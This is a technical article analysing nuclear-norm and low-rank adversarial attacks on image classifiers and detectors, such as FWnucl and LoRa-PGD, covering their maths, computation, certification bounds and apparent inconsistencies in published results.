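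The 4.8 for the random change comes from random-matrix theory. The singular values of a large n by n matrix of random plus and minus ones average about 0.85√n. For n = 32 the average is about 4.8, so the 32 values sum to about 154, and multiplying that sum by 8/255 gives 4.8.

The nuclear-norm ball therefore reaches as far as the l_2 ball of the same radius in the direction of any rank-one perturbation, including flat and single-pixel changes. In the direction of a typical random pattern, it reaches only about a fifth as far.

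Neither the nuclear-norm ball of radius 1 nor the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the other, and measurements of attacks reflect this. On CIFAR-10, Kazemi and colleagues report that their nuclear-norm attack at radius 1 produced an average largest pixel change of about 0.24, nearly eight times 8/255. Auto-attack, a standard collection of strong attacks, produced perturbations with a nuclear norm of about 4.1 when limited to 8/255 in l_infinity. A scrambled change to every pixel necessarily has a large nuclear norm, so when Kazemi and colleagues call l_infinity perturbations at larger radii "heavily distorted" in the nuclear norm, they are describing the pattern of the change, which is not evidence that people find it more visible.

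Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness Against All Adversarial l_p-Perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found a similar separation between two l_p norms. They attacked normally trained models inside an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball, choosing radii so that neither ball contained the other. None of the adversarial examples from one ball lay in the other, so gaps in coverage are not limited to matrix norms.

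Comparisons at equal nuclear norm favour low-rank attacks. Suppose that a PGD perturbation of one channel has the same norms as the random pattern in the table, an l_2 norm of 1 and a nuclear norm of 4.8. By the rank inequality, a rank-three perturbation with the same nuclear norm must have an l_2 norm of at least 4.8/√3, or about 2.8. Savostianova and colleagues match LoRa-PGD to ordinary PGD by nuclear norm in their second set of experiments. The low-rank attack can then use a perturbation with a larger l_2 norm, so any advantage it shows may come from that larger norm as well as from its structure.

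Image size matters too. On a 224 by 224 grid, the usual input size for ImageNet models, a flat change of nuclear norm 1 moves each pixel by only 1/224, or about one brightness step. A flat change of eight steps, which has nuclear norm 1 on CIFAR-10, has nuclear norm 7 on ImageNet. Kazemi and colleagues judged by eye that perturbations become noticeable above radius 1 on CIFAR-10 and above radius 10 on ImageNet. For patterns that spread across the whole image, the larger grid accounts for most of this difference, though Kazemi and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the dataset.

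### Counting three colour channels

Researchers combine the nuclear norms of the three colour channels in different ways, and the choice changes how much an l_2 certificate covers.

Kazemi and colleagues define the colour norm as the sum over the three channels. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) also sums over the channels, but uses the sum to penalise large perturbations rather than to set a fixed limit. Savostianova and colleagues take the average. One could also cap each channel separately.

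| Rule at nuclear radius 1 | Largest l_2 norm of the whole perturbation | Nuclear radius covered by an l_2 certificate of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The three norms sum to at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each norm is at most 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| The three norms average at most 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The squared l_2 norm of a colour perturbation is the sum of the squared l_2 norms of its channels. If the channels' nuclear norms sum to at most 1, the perturbation's l_2 norm is also at most 1, by the same cross-term argument as for singular values. If each channel may use the full radius, a rank-one change of size 1 in each gives a combined l_2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. Under the averaging rule, an attacker can leave two channels unchanged and put a change of size 3 in the remaining one.

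The same perturbation can therefore have three different nuclear norms. A flat change of size 1 in each channel has a nuclear norm of 3 if the channel norms are summed, and 1 if they are averaged or only the largest is used. Its l_2 norm is 1.73 either way. The l_2 norm can easily exceed the stated nuclear norm if the channel norms are averaged, but never if they are summed.

### The sizes reported for FWnucl

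Kazemi and colleagues (2022) report that, for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, successful perturbations from their nuclear-norm attack, FWnucl, at radius 1 had an average l_2 norm of 1.64 and an average nuclear norm of 1.01. These averages are inconsistent with their printed definition of the nuclear norm, which sums over channels. Under that definition, the l_2 norm of every perturbation is at most its nuclear norm, so the average l_2 norm over the same images cannot exceed the average nuclear norm.

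The other FWnucl results on colour images follow the same pattern. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the reported l_2 and nuclear norms are 1.49 and 1.00 at radius 1, 3.54 and 2.93 at radius 3, and 5.14 and 4.79 at radius 5. On ImageNet, they are 1.45 and 1.0 at radius 1. MNIST images have a single channel, so the rule for combining channels makes no difference, and the l_2 norm of 0.90 is smaller than the nuclear norm of 1.26, as expected.

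The most likely explanation is that the code limits each channel to the full radius and reports a nuclear norm on the scale of one channel, such as the average. Kazemi and colleagues do not say this; it is an inference from the published numbers, which it fits well. A cap of 1 on each channel allows an l_2 norm of up to 1.73, and 1.64 is just below that. In all the pairs above, the l_2 norm is also less than 1.73 times the nuclear norm.

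The Auto-attack figures support this reading. At an l_infinity radius of 8/255, the reported nuclear norm is about 4.1. One channel of random signs at this radius has a nuclear norm of about 4.8, so three channels would sum to about 14.5. If 4.1 were the sum over three channels, each would have a nuclear norm of about 1.4 and an l_2 norm of nearly 1. The perturbation would then consist mostly of one or two simple patterns per channel, but Kazemi and colleagues describe the noise from standard l_p attacks as unstructured.

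There is also a public re-implementation of the group version of FWnucl, which confines each step to one block of pixels. It is adapted from the software for *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2024), a paper on attacks that alter groups of pixels. At each step, the re-implementation gives every colour channel its own rank-one pattern at the full radius. This shows how easily a per-channel limit can arise in practice, although the code is not the original.

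Clipping cannot explain the discrepancy. Kazemi and colleagues ignore the limits on pixel values during the search and clip the finished image to the range from 0 to 1. Because the original pixels were in that range, clipping never enlarges a pixel's change, so it cannot increase the l_2 norm. It can still increase the nuclear norm by disturbing the perturbation's low-rank pattern. For example, raising every pixel of a 2 by 2 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation whose l_2 and nuclear norms are both 0.2. If one pixel was already white, clipping removes its change, and the l_2 norm falls to 0.173 while the nuclear norm rises to 0.224. This effect probably explains how the MNIST perturbations reached a nuclear norm of 1.26 at radius 1.

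A cap on the average would also permit an l_2 norm of 1.64 at radius 1 if the attack spread its changes fairly evenly over the channels. Only the original code could rule out such a cap. With either rule, an FWnucl perturbation can have an l_2 norm larger than its stated radius. This matters for Kazemi and colleagues' test of smoothed classifiers, which sets the nuclear radius equal to the certified l_2 radius. If the cap applied to the sum of the channels' nuclear norms, the attack could never leave the certified ball. With a cap of 0.5 on each channel, it could reach an l_2 norm of 0.87.

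### Guarantees larger than the inclusion

The certified radius obtained from norm-ball inclusion is a lower bound. A model may resist much larger nuclear-norm perturbations than its l_2 certificate covers, and an analysis that uses more information about the model can establish a larger radius.

One way to certify a larger nuclear-norm ball is to add a second certificate. Suppose that a classifier of 28 by 28 MNIST images has an l_1 certificate of radius 1 and an l_infinity certificate of radius 0.1. The l_1 certificate alone covers a nuclear-norm ball of radius 1/28, or about 0.036, and the l_infinity certificate alone covers one of radius 0.1. Any perturbation outside both certified balls has an l_1 norm above 1 and an entry above 0.1 in absolute value. Croce and Hein calculate the smallest l_2 norm that such a perturbation can have, which here is about 0.105. Since the nuclear norm is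 never smaller than the l_2 norm, the two certificates together cover a nuclear-norm ball of radius at least 0.105.

The gain is much greater if the classifier is linear around the image. A linear classifier that gives two points the same label also gives that label to every point on the line between them. The guarantee therefore extends to the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein's formula for the largest l_2 ball inside the hull gives a radius of 1/√10, or about 0.316, which is about three times the radius that the better of the two certificates gives alone. The nuclear radius is the same. Changing ten pixels in one row by 0.1 each reaches the edge of the hull, and this rank-one change has an l_2 norm and a nuclear norm of 0.316. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged,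 are linear within regions of the input space. Croce and Hein train such networks to push the region boundaries away from the training images, so that the stronger guarantee applies.

The gradient is the other source of loss. The linear model with a lead of 1.5 and gradient singular values of 3 and 1 had an exact nuclear radius of 0.5, which is the lead divided by the gradient's spectral norm. Dividing the lead by the gradient's l_2 norm gives an l_2 radius of 1.5/3.16, or 0.47, so converting the l_2 certificate to a nuclear one loses about 5% of the true radius.

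On larger grids the loss can be much greater. If a linear model's gradient on a 32 by 32 channel is a pattern of random signs, its l_2 norm is 32 and its spectral norm is about 10.8, so the true nuclear radius is about three times the l_2 radius. The ratio is largest when all 32 singular values are equal, at √32, or about 5.7. If the gradient has rank one, the two radii are equal, so the l_2 certificate is already the best possible for the nuclear norm.

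## How low-rank attacks are computed

Attacks inside a nuclear-norm ball tend to have low rank because the ball's extreme points, those that do not lie between two other points of the ball, all have rank one. A linear function on a ball reaches its maximum at an extreme point, so the search moves toward these points. Combettes and Pokutta describe the nuclear-norm ball as the smallest convex set that contains every rank-one matrix of nuclear norm 1. In the l_1 ball, each extreme point changes a single pixel, up or down, so a 32 by 32 channel has 2,048 of them. The extreme points of the l_infinity ball change every pixel by the full budget.

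Suppose the loss gradient for a 2 by 2 image has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). For each norm, the table shows which perturbation of size 1 raises the linear approximation of the loss most, and by how much.

| Norm | Best perturbation (row 1; row 2) | Rise in the approximated loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1, 0; 0, 0 | 3 |
| l_2 | 0.73, 0.49; 0.49, 0 | 4.12 |
| l_infinity | 1, 1; 1, ±1 | 7 |
| Nuclear | 0.8, 0.4; 0.4, 0.2 | 4 |

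The nuclear-norm attack changes the bottom-right pixel by 0.2, even though that pixel has no effect on the approximated loss. This happens because the row and column profiles of the best rank-one pattern are both about (0.89, 0.45), so their outer product is non-zero in every cell.

### Reasons for wanting structure

Kazemi and colleagues wanted to test defences that may work only because ordinary attacks lack structure. Their main example is ME-Net, which deletes random pixels from an image and fills them in by matrix estimation, a technique that assumes the image has roughly low rank. Photographs nearly meet this assumption but unstructured perturbations do not, so the reconstruction tends to remove the perturbations. A low-rank perturbation shares the image's structure, so it should be more likely to survive.

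FWnucl was also meant to produce perturbations that resemble blur, but the resemblance is only visual. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, whereas FWnucl adds a pattern to the image. The nuclear norm does not favour smooth patterns either, because shuffling the rows of a perturbation leaves its singular values unchanged, and even a perturbation that alters a single pixel has rank one, so any smoothness must come from the network's gradients.

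Some earlier attacks also restricted the search to structured patterns. Kazemi and colleagues mention one limited to low frequencies and another limited to the image's leading singular vectors. Both fix the available patterns in advance, mainly to shorten the search, whereas FWnucl derives a new pattern from the gradient at every step.

### One step of FWnucl

FWnucl uses the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, had already used it for adversarial examples because PGD tends to end near or on the boundary of the allowed set. Frank-Wolfe attacks on l_p balls tend to stay in the interior and so need smaller perturbations, as Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conditional Gradient Methods*. FWnucl gets little of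 this benefit because its perturbations use nearly the whole radius. Its main advantage is that it never has to project onto the nuclear-norm ball.

For one channel, write δ for the current perturbation, which starts at zero, and ρ for the radius. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss at x + δ.
2. Find the top singular vectors u and v of G, which are the row and column profiles of its strongest pattern.
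3. Form the extreme point S = ρuvᵀ.
4. Choose a step size γ between 0 and 1.
5. Replace δ with (1 − γ)δ + γS.

The last line is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so the new δ is in the ball too.

For the gradient above and a radius of 0.5, the extreme point S has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). If γ is 0.5, δ becomes half of S, with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.05) and nuclear norm 0.25.

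Now suppose the gradient at the new image has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 3). Its strongest pattern gives an extreme point with rows (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4). With γ = 0.2, the attack keeps 80% of the old perturbation and adds 20% of this point, which gives rows (0.18, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.12). The new perturbation has singular values 0.2 and 0.1, so its rank is now two and its nuclear norm is 0.3.

Step 2 does not require all the singular vectors. The simplest method starts with any vector, multiplies it by G and then by the transpose of G, and repeats. For the first gradient, the starting vector (1, 0) becomes (13, 6) after one round and (205, 102) after two. The ratio of the entries is then 2.01, close to the true profile's ratio of 2. FWnucl uses the Lanczos algorithm, which converges faster because it combines all the vectors produced along the way instead of keeping only the last.

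For step 4, Kazemi and colleagues describe two options. A line search tries several values of γ and keeps the one with the highest loss. The cheaper "short step" computes γ from a formula:

γ = ⟨G, S − δ⟩ / (K‖S − δ‖²), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The numerator is the rise that the linear approximation predicts for a full move to S, and K is a bound on how fast the gradient can change. Nobody knows a useful K for a typical network, so in practice it has to be tuned. The line search avoids this tuning but can be slow. The group version's re-implementation on Hugging Face runs 25 rounds of line search per step and evaluates the loss twice in each round, so at its default of 200 steps, the line search alone takes 10,000 passes through the network.

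The published description of FWnucl contains two sign errors that cancel, so the printed formula still gives the right direction. Kazemi and colleagues define step 3 as a minimisation but print the maximiser as its solution, and they insert the negative of the gradient that the definition calls for. Their algorithm also updates the image rather than δ, so an implementer must add the original image to each extreme point.

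### Rank and running time

Each step multiplies the current perturbation δ by a number, which cannot raise its rank, and adds a matrix of rank one. Since δ starts at zero, its rank after t steps is at most t. Braun and colleagues give the bound as t + 1, which also covers a starting point of rank one.

The bound holds for each colour channel, however the attack combines the channels' norms. If the attack limits each channel's norm separately, every channel receives its own pattern at each step. If it limits the sum of the norms, the best step changes only the channel whose gradient has the largest spectral norm.

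The bound alone does not ensure low rank. Kazemi and colleagues ran 20 steps on CIFAR-10, where a channel has rank at most 32, and 100 steps on ImageNet, where the maximum is 224. But the perturbation sizes they report suggest much simpler perturbations than the bound allows. If the radius applies to each channel, the average l_2 norm of 1.64 for ResNet-18 at radius 1 amounts to about 0.95 per channel. In a matrix with that l_2 norm and a nuclear norm of 1.01, the largest singular value must account for at least 88% of the nuclear norm.

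PGD could search the same ball, but it would have to project after every step. Projection onto the nuclear-norm ball computes the matrix's full singular value decomposition, subtracts the same amount from every singular value, and sets negative results to zero. The amount is chosen so that the remaining values sum to the radius. With singular values 3 and 1 and a radius of 2.5, the amount is 0.75 and the new values are 2.25 and 0.25. With a radius of 1, the amount is 2 and the second value becomes zero. Projection can therefore also produce a low-rank matrix, but it takes more computation per step.

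Fully decomposing an n by n channel takes work that grows as n³. Each matrix-vector multiplication in Lanczos takes about n² operations, and a modest number of them is usually enough. At n = 224, n³ is about 11 million and n² about 50,000. Combettes and Pokutta timed both tasks on random matrices and found that the linear step's advantage grew with matrix size.

Such savings matter only if the decomposition takes a noticeable share of the attack's time, which also includes computing the network's gradients. Timings by Savostianova and colleagues indicate that it does. On an NVIDIA A100 processor, ten steps of ordinary PGD on a batch of 100 ImageNet images took 717 milliseconds for a standard ResNet-50. Reducing the perturbations to a chosen rank by singular value decomposition, once after the last step, added 2,450 milliseconds. At that speed, a decomposition after each of the ten steps would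 add more than 24 seconds. On CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller, one round of decomposition added about 100 milliseconds to an attack that took 275.

Frank-Wolfe may need more steps, though. *Weak Proximal Newton Oracles for Composite Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that, for convex problems, its convergence on nuclear-norm balls is only sublinear, so each further digit of accuracy takes many times more steps than the last. Combettes and Pokutta cite a weaker guarantee for non-convex losses such as a network's. At each step, the linear approximation predicts a largest possible rise in the loss within the ball, and the smallest of these predictions over t steps shrinks like 1/√t. Halving it takes four times as many steps, and even a value of zero does not show that the attack has found the highest loss. An attacker can often ignore these limits, because the attack succeeds as soon as the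 label changes.

### Clipping to valid pixel values

FWnucl clips only the finished image, and Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee applies only to the image before clipping. To keep the guarantee for the final image, step 3 would have to find the best point in the overlap between the nuclear-norm ball and the set of valid images, and the top singular vectors do not give that point.

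Clipping can raise the rank as well as the nuclear norm. The effect is probably largest on MNIST, where most of the background is black and clipping removes every negative change to a black pixel. Because the search never evaluates the clipped image, much of its budget may go to changes that clipping later removes.

### Localised changes and an error in the group rule

Kazemi and colleagues confine the change to part of an image by dividing the pixels into groups, for example by outlining objects. They define the group norm as the sum of the nuclear norms of the groups. The extreme points of this norm's ball are rank-one patterns that are zero outside a single group. Each step therefore alters one group, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

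The group version localises the change. On MNIST images of 784 pixels, successful attacks on one network at radius 1 altered 466 pixels on average without groups and 55 with them. For a CIFAR-10 network, with images of 1,024 pixels, the averages were 1,022 and 148.

An attacker can also give each group a weight that divides the radius available there, so a weight of 2 halves the largest change allowed in that group. Kazemi and colleagues suggest low weights for regions where pixel values vary a lot, since people are less likely to notice changes there.

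At each step, the attack should choose the group whose block of the gradient has the largest spectral norm, because the best rank-one pattern of size ρ in a block raises the approximated loss by ρ times the block's largest singular value. In the weighted version, it should choose the group with the largest spectral norm divided by the weight. This rule follows from the duality of the spectral and nuclear norms, and Combettes and Pokutta's formula for the linear step gives the same result. Both the 2020 and the 2022 versions of the paper mistakenly print a rule that selects the group with the largest nuclear norm.

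The two rules can select different blocks. Suppose one block of the gradient has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another has 1.5 in every cell. The singular values are 2 and 2 in the first block, and 3 and 0 in the second. The printed rule selects the first block, because its nuclear norm is 4 rather than 3, but the best pattern there gains only 2ρ, compared with 3ρ in the second block.

In a k by k block, the nuclear norm is at most k times the spectral norm, so the printed rule always obtains at least 1/k of the best possible gain, and usually much more. More seriously, the attack can get stuck. If the current perturbation is already better, to first order, than the best pattern in the wrongly chosen group, moving toward that pattern lowers the loss. An exact line search may then choose a step of zero, which leaves the gradient and the chosen group the same at every later step.

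The re-implementation on Hugging Face follows the printed rule. It divides small images into 4 by 4 blocks and larger ones into 32 by 32 blocks, adds up all the singular values of each block over the three colour channels, and keeps the block with the highest total. Since this code gives every channel its own pattern at the full radius, it should add up only the largest singular value from each channel, which would be a one-line change.

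We cannot tell from the published formulas which rule Kazemi and colleagues used in their experiments. If they used the printed rule, their results may understate what the group attack can do. The error does not invalidate their adversarial examples, because every pattern the printed rule selects is still inside the ball.

Kazemi and colleagues compare FWnucl with StrAttack, an earlier attack by Xu and colleagues (2018) that also limits the number of altered groups. StrAttack uses the group lasso, which adds up the l_2 norms of the groups, and solves the resulting problem with ADMM, a method that splits it into simpler parts and alternates between them. The group lasso favours perturbations that leave most groups untouched, but within a group it penalises scrambled and simple patterns equally if they have the same l_2 norm. The nuclear group norm also favours simple patterns within each group.

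### Fixing the rank in advance

FWnucl limits the nuclear norm of the perturbation but does not set its rank in advance. LoRa-PGD, by Savostianova and colleagues, sets a maximum rank and enforces it by writing each channel of the perturbation as a product UV. For a 32 by 32 channel and a maximum rank of 3, U is 32 by 3 and V is 3 by 32, so their product has rank at most 3.

At each step, the attack multiplies U and V, scales the product to a chosen l_2 norm, adds it to the image and clips the result. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to U and V, divides each gradient by its length, and adds the result to the corresponding factor. This takes little extra computation, because each of these gradients is the pixel gradient, which PGD also computes, multiplied by one matrix. Ten steps on the ImageNet batch took 728 milliseconds at a tenth of full rank, compared with 717 for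 PGD. Unlike FWnucl, LoRa-PGD clips at every step, so the search accounts for the limit on pixel values. The final clipping can still raise the perturbation's rank.

If the gradient G stayed fixed, the best rank-one perturbation of a given l_2 length would be the same pattern uvᵀ that FWnucl uses. At rank r, it would combine the r strongest patterns of G in proportion to their singular values. For the gradient with rows (3, 2) and (2, 0), a rank-one perturbation gains at most 4 per unit of l_2 length, and a perturbation of any rank gains at most 4.12. Restricting the rank therefore reduces the gain only a little when a few patterns dominate the gradient, but a lot when the singular values are nearly equal.

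Perturbations of limited rank do not form a convex set, because the average of two rank-one patterns usually has rank two. LoRa-PGD therefore has no counterpart to the Frank-Wolfe guarantee, and its results depend on the starting point. Savostianova and colleagues tried a random start, in which one factor is zero so that the search begins at the original image. They also tried starting from a single FGSM step, computed on either the attacked model or a standard model and then reduced to the chosen rank. PGD's results did not depend on the starting point.

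The factors also take less space to store. At rank r, an m by n channel needs r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so a 32 by 32 channel takes 192 numbers at rank 3 instead of 1,024. At rank 16, the factors take as much space as the full channel. The smaller size at low rank helps a trainer who computes perturbations in advance and stores them, but the attack still has to compute the network's gradient at every pixel.

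Savostianova and colleagues motivate the method by claiming that PGD's perturbations are already approximately low-rank. Their evidence is that PGD noticeably changes only some of an image's singular values. This evidence is indirect, because a full-rank perturbation can leave an image's singular values unchanged. For example, an image with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) has singular values 1 and 0.5. Swapping its two non-zero pixels preserves these values, but the perturbation, with rows (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), has full rank. The singular values of the perturbation itself would be better evidence.

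Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeat this measurement on 1,000 images per setting in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* and report that about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet are close to zero. They also treat the image as one long list of numbers and prove that, if the network is roughly linear near the image, the smallest successful perturbation lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. This is a different kind of low rank, and it does not bound the perturbation's rank as a matrix. For example, in a linear two-class model whose weights form a random pattern of plus and minus ones, the smallest perturbation is a multiple of the weights, and on a 32 by 32 grid such a pattern almost always has full rank or close to it.

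The restricted space is still useful to an attacker who can only query the model and cannot compute its gradients. Liu and colleagues collect gradients from a different model, train an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) on the most important parts of those gradients, and draw the attack's random trial directions from the compressed space. The basic forms of FWnucl and LoRa-PGD need the attacked model's own gradients.

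### One perturbation for a whole video

Jacob and colleagues search for a single perturbation that makes an object detector miss the people and vehicles in every frame of a video. An l_1 attack on video leaves flickering patches around moving objects, which a viewer is likely to notice, so they use the nuclear norm to steer the perturbation toward regular patterns in the background. Their perturbation is low-rank over the image grid, as in FWnucl, whereas in the video methods that inspired them, low rank usually means that the background stays nearly the same from frame to frame.

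The attack subtracts a penalty from the average loss over all frames instead of limiting the perturbation to a ball. For each channel, the penalty is λ₁ times the nuclear norm plus λ₂/2 times the squared l_2 norm. The loss rewards wrong labels for pixels inside and outside the detected objects and includes a term for the detector's confidence in its boxes.

The optimiser, an exponentiated gradient method, stores the perturbation as singular vectors and strengths. At each step, it takes logarithms of the strengths (after adding 1), adds the new gradient, and computes a full singular value decomposition of the result. The method is "optimistic" in that it also uses the difference between the last two gradients to anticipate the next one. Each pattern in the decomposition has a score θ. When λ₂ is negligible, the new strength is

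exp( max(θ − λ₁, 0) / η ) − 1,

where η grows as the gradients change from step to step, which makes the updates more cautious. A pattern with a score of λ₁ or less gets a strength of exactly zero, and this is how the penalty removes weak patterns. With λ₁ = 0.1 and η = 1, scores of 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 give strengths of 0, 1.72 and 6.39, so the strongest patterns pull far ahead. A larger λ₂ restrains that growth, and the full formula then requires the Lambert function, which inverts y = x·eˣ.

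The perturbation applied to the video uses an average of all the strengths so far, weighted towards later steps. Jacob and colleagues combine these averages with the newest singular vectors, so keeping only the top k strengths limits the rank to k. Their low-rank variant uses k = 1.

Computing a full decomposition at every step loses the computational advantage of FWnucl, and the frames are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. However, the attacker needs only one perturbation for an entire clip, which may have thousands of frames. Jacob and colleagues assume a fixed camera and report that the penalty weights may need tuning for each task.

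The penalty also makes the size of the perturbation hard to predict. On one surveillance dataset, the perturbations had an average nuclear norm of 41.3, with a standard deviation of 16.6 across scenes. To compare such an attack with a certificate, one has to measure each perturbation after the search, whereas FWnucl sets the radius beforehand.

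## Attack experiments on models without a guarantee

When a model has no certificate, researchers can only attack it and measure its accuracy on the perturbed images. This accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. It also depends on the attack's budget, and budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Low-rank attacks clearly succeed against networks trained to resist l_p attacks, but it is harder to show that their low rank is the reason.

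### FWnucl on CIFAR-10

Kazemi and colleagues ran 20 steps of FWnucl against networks adversarially trained with PGD at an l_infinity radius of 8/255 and against ME-Net, the defence based on low-rank reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network and defence | No attack | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 3 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
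| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 81.25 | 44.28 | 3.06 | 49.95 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 85.10 | 43.16 | 2.82 | 52.49 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 87.03 | 40.97 | 2.64 | 53.01 |
| ResNet-18, ME-Net | 93.45 | 29.66 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| WideResNet, ME-Net | 95.27 | 40.09 | 16.04 | 12.73 |
| ResNet-50, ME-Net | 92.09 | 47.66 | 17.81 | 9.14 |

Against the adversarially trained networks, FWnucl at radius 1 lowers accuracy by 6 to 12 points more than PGD, and at radius 3 it reduces accuracy to almost zero. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the collapse at radius 3 to the global, low-rank structure of the perturbations, but their size alone could explain much of it. A uniform change of nuclear norm 3 moves every pixel of a channel by 24/255, three times the limit used in training. On a similarly trained network, the radius-3 perturbations had an average l_2 norm of 3.54, while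 no perturbation within the training limit of 8/255 can exceed 1.74.

The advantage at radius 1 is also less certain than it looks. In a separate experiment on the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18, FWnucl used only 10 steps but started from a random point, and at the same radius it reduced accuracy to 38.04% instead of 44.28%. Changing the search procedure therefore shifted accuracy by about as much as the gap between FWnucl and PGD on that network.

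PGD is a much stronger attack on ME-Net than FWnucl at radius 1, and on the two larger networks it is also stronger at radius 3. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ME-Net's reconstruction removed unstructured perturbations and let low-rank ones through, which was the reason for testing it. On MNIST, one step of FGSM reduced a ME-Net network's accuracy to 46.18%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it only to 74.88%. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking, in which a defence gives an attacker misleading gradients without removing the adversarial examples. If so, neither MNIST result is strong evidence of how robust ME-Net is.

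The ranking of attacks can also change with the dataset. One newer defence, adversarial weight perturbation, disturbs the network's weights as well as its training images. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained this way scored 36.46% under FWnucl at radius 1 and 53.90% under Auto-attack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the order was reversed, with 42.67% under FWnucl and 28.84% under Auto-attack.

### Averages that include unaltered images

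Kazemi and colleagues report an average l_2 norm of 0.54 for Auto-attack at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network with weight perturbation, but 1.68 at the same radius on a different network. The smaller average probably includes a zero for every image that Auto-attack did not turn into an adversarial example.

The arithmetic supports this reading. Auto-attack lowered accuracy from 85.57% to 53.90%, so it succeeded on 31.67% of the images. If each successful perturbation had an l_2 norm of 1.7 and all the others counted as zero, the average would be 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.11 at 4/255. Both averages match the published numbers.

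Auto-attack's perturbations are therefore longer than the table's figures, and FWnucl's disadvantage in l_2 is smaller. Auto-attack's average structural similarity (SSIM) is also too high, because unaltered images score a perfect 1. At 8/255 the average is 0.98, but the images that Auto-attack altered would average about 0.94.

### ImageNet and the reported 23% advantage

Kazemi and colleagues used 1,000 validation images and a ResNet-50 with l_infinity adversarial training for their main ImageNet comparison. The network classified 66.66% of the unaltered images correctly. In this comparison, they averaged the norms over successful attacks only.

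| Attack | Accuracy | l_2 | Nuclear norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 51.58% | 1.45 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 3 | 24.90% | 3.62 | 2.91 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 5 | 11.01% | 5.31 | 4.86 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 30.65% | 11.57 | 59.07 | 0.90 |
| Auto-attack, 4/255 | 46.23% | 5.94 | 31.05 | 0.96 |
| Auto-attack, 8/255 | 25.19% | 11.76 | 60.95 | 0.89 |
| Auto-attack, 16/255 | 2.87% | 23.11 | 120.40 | 0.72 |

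According to the accompanying text, accuracy under FWnucl at radius 3 is 23% lower than under Auto-attack at 8/255. The table shows 24.90% against 25.19%, a difference of about three images in a thousand. The two attacks are about equally strong at these settings, so only the table's other columns can support the published case for FWnucl.

FWnucl reaches that accuracy with less than a third of the l_2 norm. The abstract reports a similar comparison on 4,000 images, where FWnucl left 6.62% accuracy with an average l_2 norm of 5.80, while PGD at 8/255 left 18.9% with 11.69. But an l_infinity attack is not designed to keep the l_2 norm small. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by 8/255 gives an l_2 norm of 12.17, and both PGD and Auto-attack come close to that maximum. The relevant comparison is with an attack that also limits the l_2 norm.

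Kazemi and colleagues ran such an attack, FWnucl, on an ImageNet network trained at l_2 radius 0.5, using 10,000 images. The network's accuracy was 58.89%, 53.74% and 49.33% under Auto-attack at l_2 radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Under FWnucl it was 60.91%, 54.24% and 57.9% at the same nuclear-norm radii, so FWnucl was the weaker attack at every radius. Accuracy under FWnucl also rises between radius 1 and radius 1.5, which cannot happen with a perfect search because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Either the search failed at the larger radius or the table has a misprint.

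### Comparisons at equal l_2 norm

Kazemi and colleagues again used 1,000 images to test the attacks on an l_2-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and they reported enough measurements to compare the attacks by more than one norm.

| Attack | Accuracy | l_2 | Nuclear norm | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 32.6% | 1.64 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Auto-attack, l_2 radius 0.5 | 65.7% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
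| Auto-attack, l_2 radius 1 | 33.7% | 1.0 | 2.09 | 0.12 |
| Auto-attack, l_infinity radius 8/255 | 24.2% | 1.68 | 4.10 | 0.031 |

FWnucl and Auto-attack reduce accuracy to almost the same level, 32.6% and 33.7%, but FWnucl uses an l_2 norm of 1.64 and Auto-attack only 1.0. At a similar l_2 norm of 1.68, the l_infinity version of Auto-attack reduces accuracy more than FWnucl does, although it isn't designed to use its l_2 norm efficiently.

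Auto-attack combines several well-tuned searches, so part of its lead over FWnucl might come from better optimisation. Plain PGD allows a fairer comparison. In another run on a ResNet-18 with the same training, 20 steps of PGD at l_2 radius 1.5 left 18.86% accuracy, and Auto-attack left 9.57%. PGD is therefore also far stronger than FWnucl, even though its perturbations have a slightly smaller l_2 norm.

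The ranking reverses when the attacks are compared at equal nuclear norm. Auto-attack perturbations at l_2 radius 0.5 have about the same nuclear norm as FWnucl perturbations at radius 1, but accuracy is twice as high under Auto-attack. As expected, each attack is stronger when the comparison uses the norm it was designed for.

Networks trained against l_infinity attacks are also weak against perturbations that aren't low-rank. On the l_infinity-trained ResNet-18, FWnucl reached 38.04% at radius 1, and Auto-attack reached 27.36% at l_2 radius 1. A tester who ran an ordinary l_2 attack would have found the weakness without using the nuclear norm.

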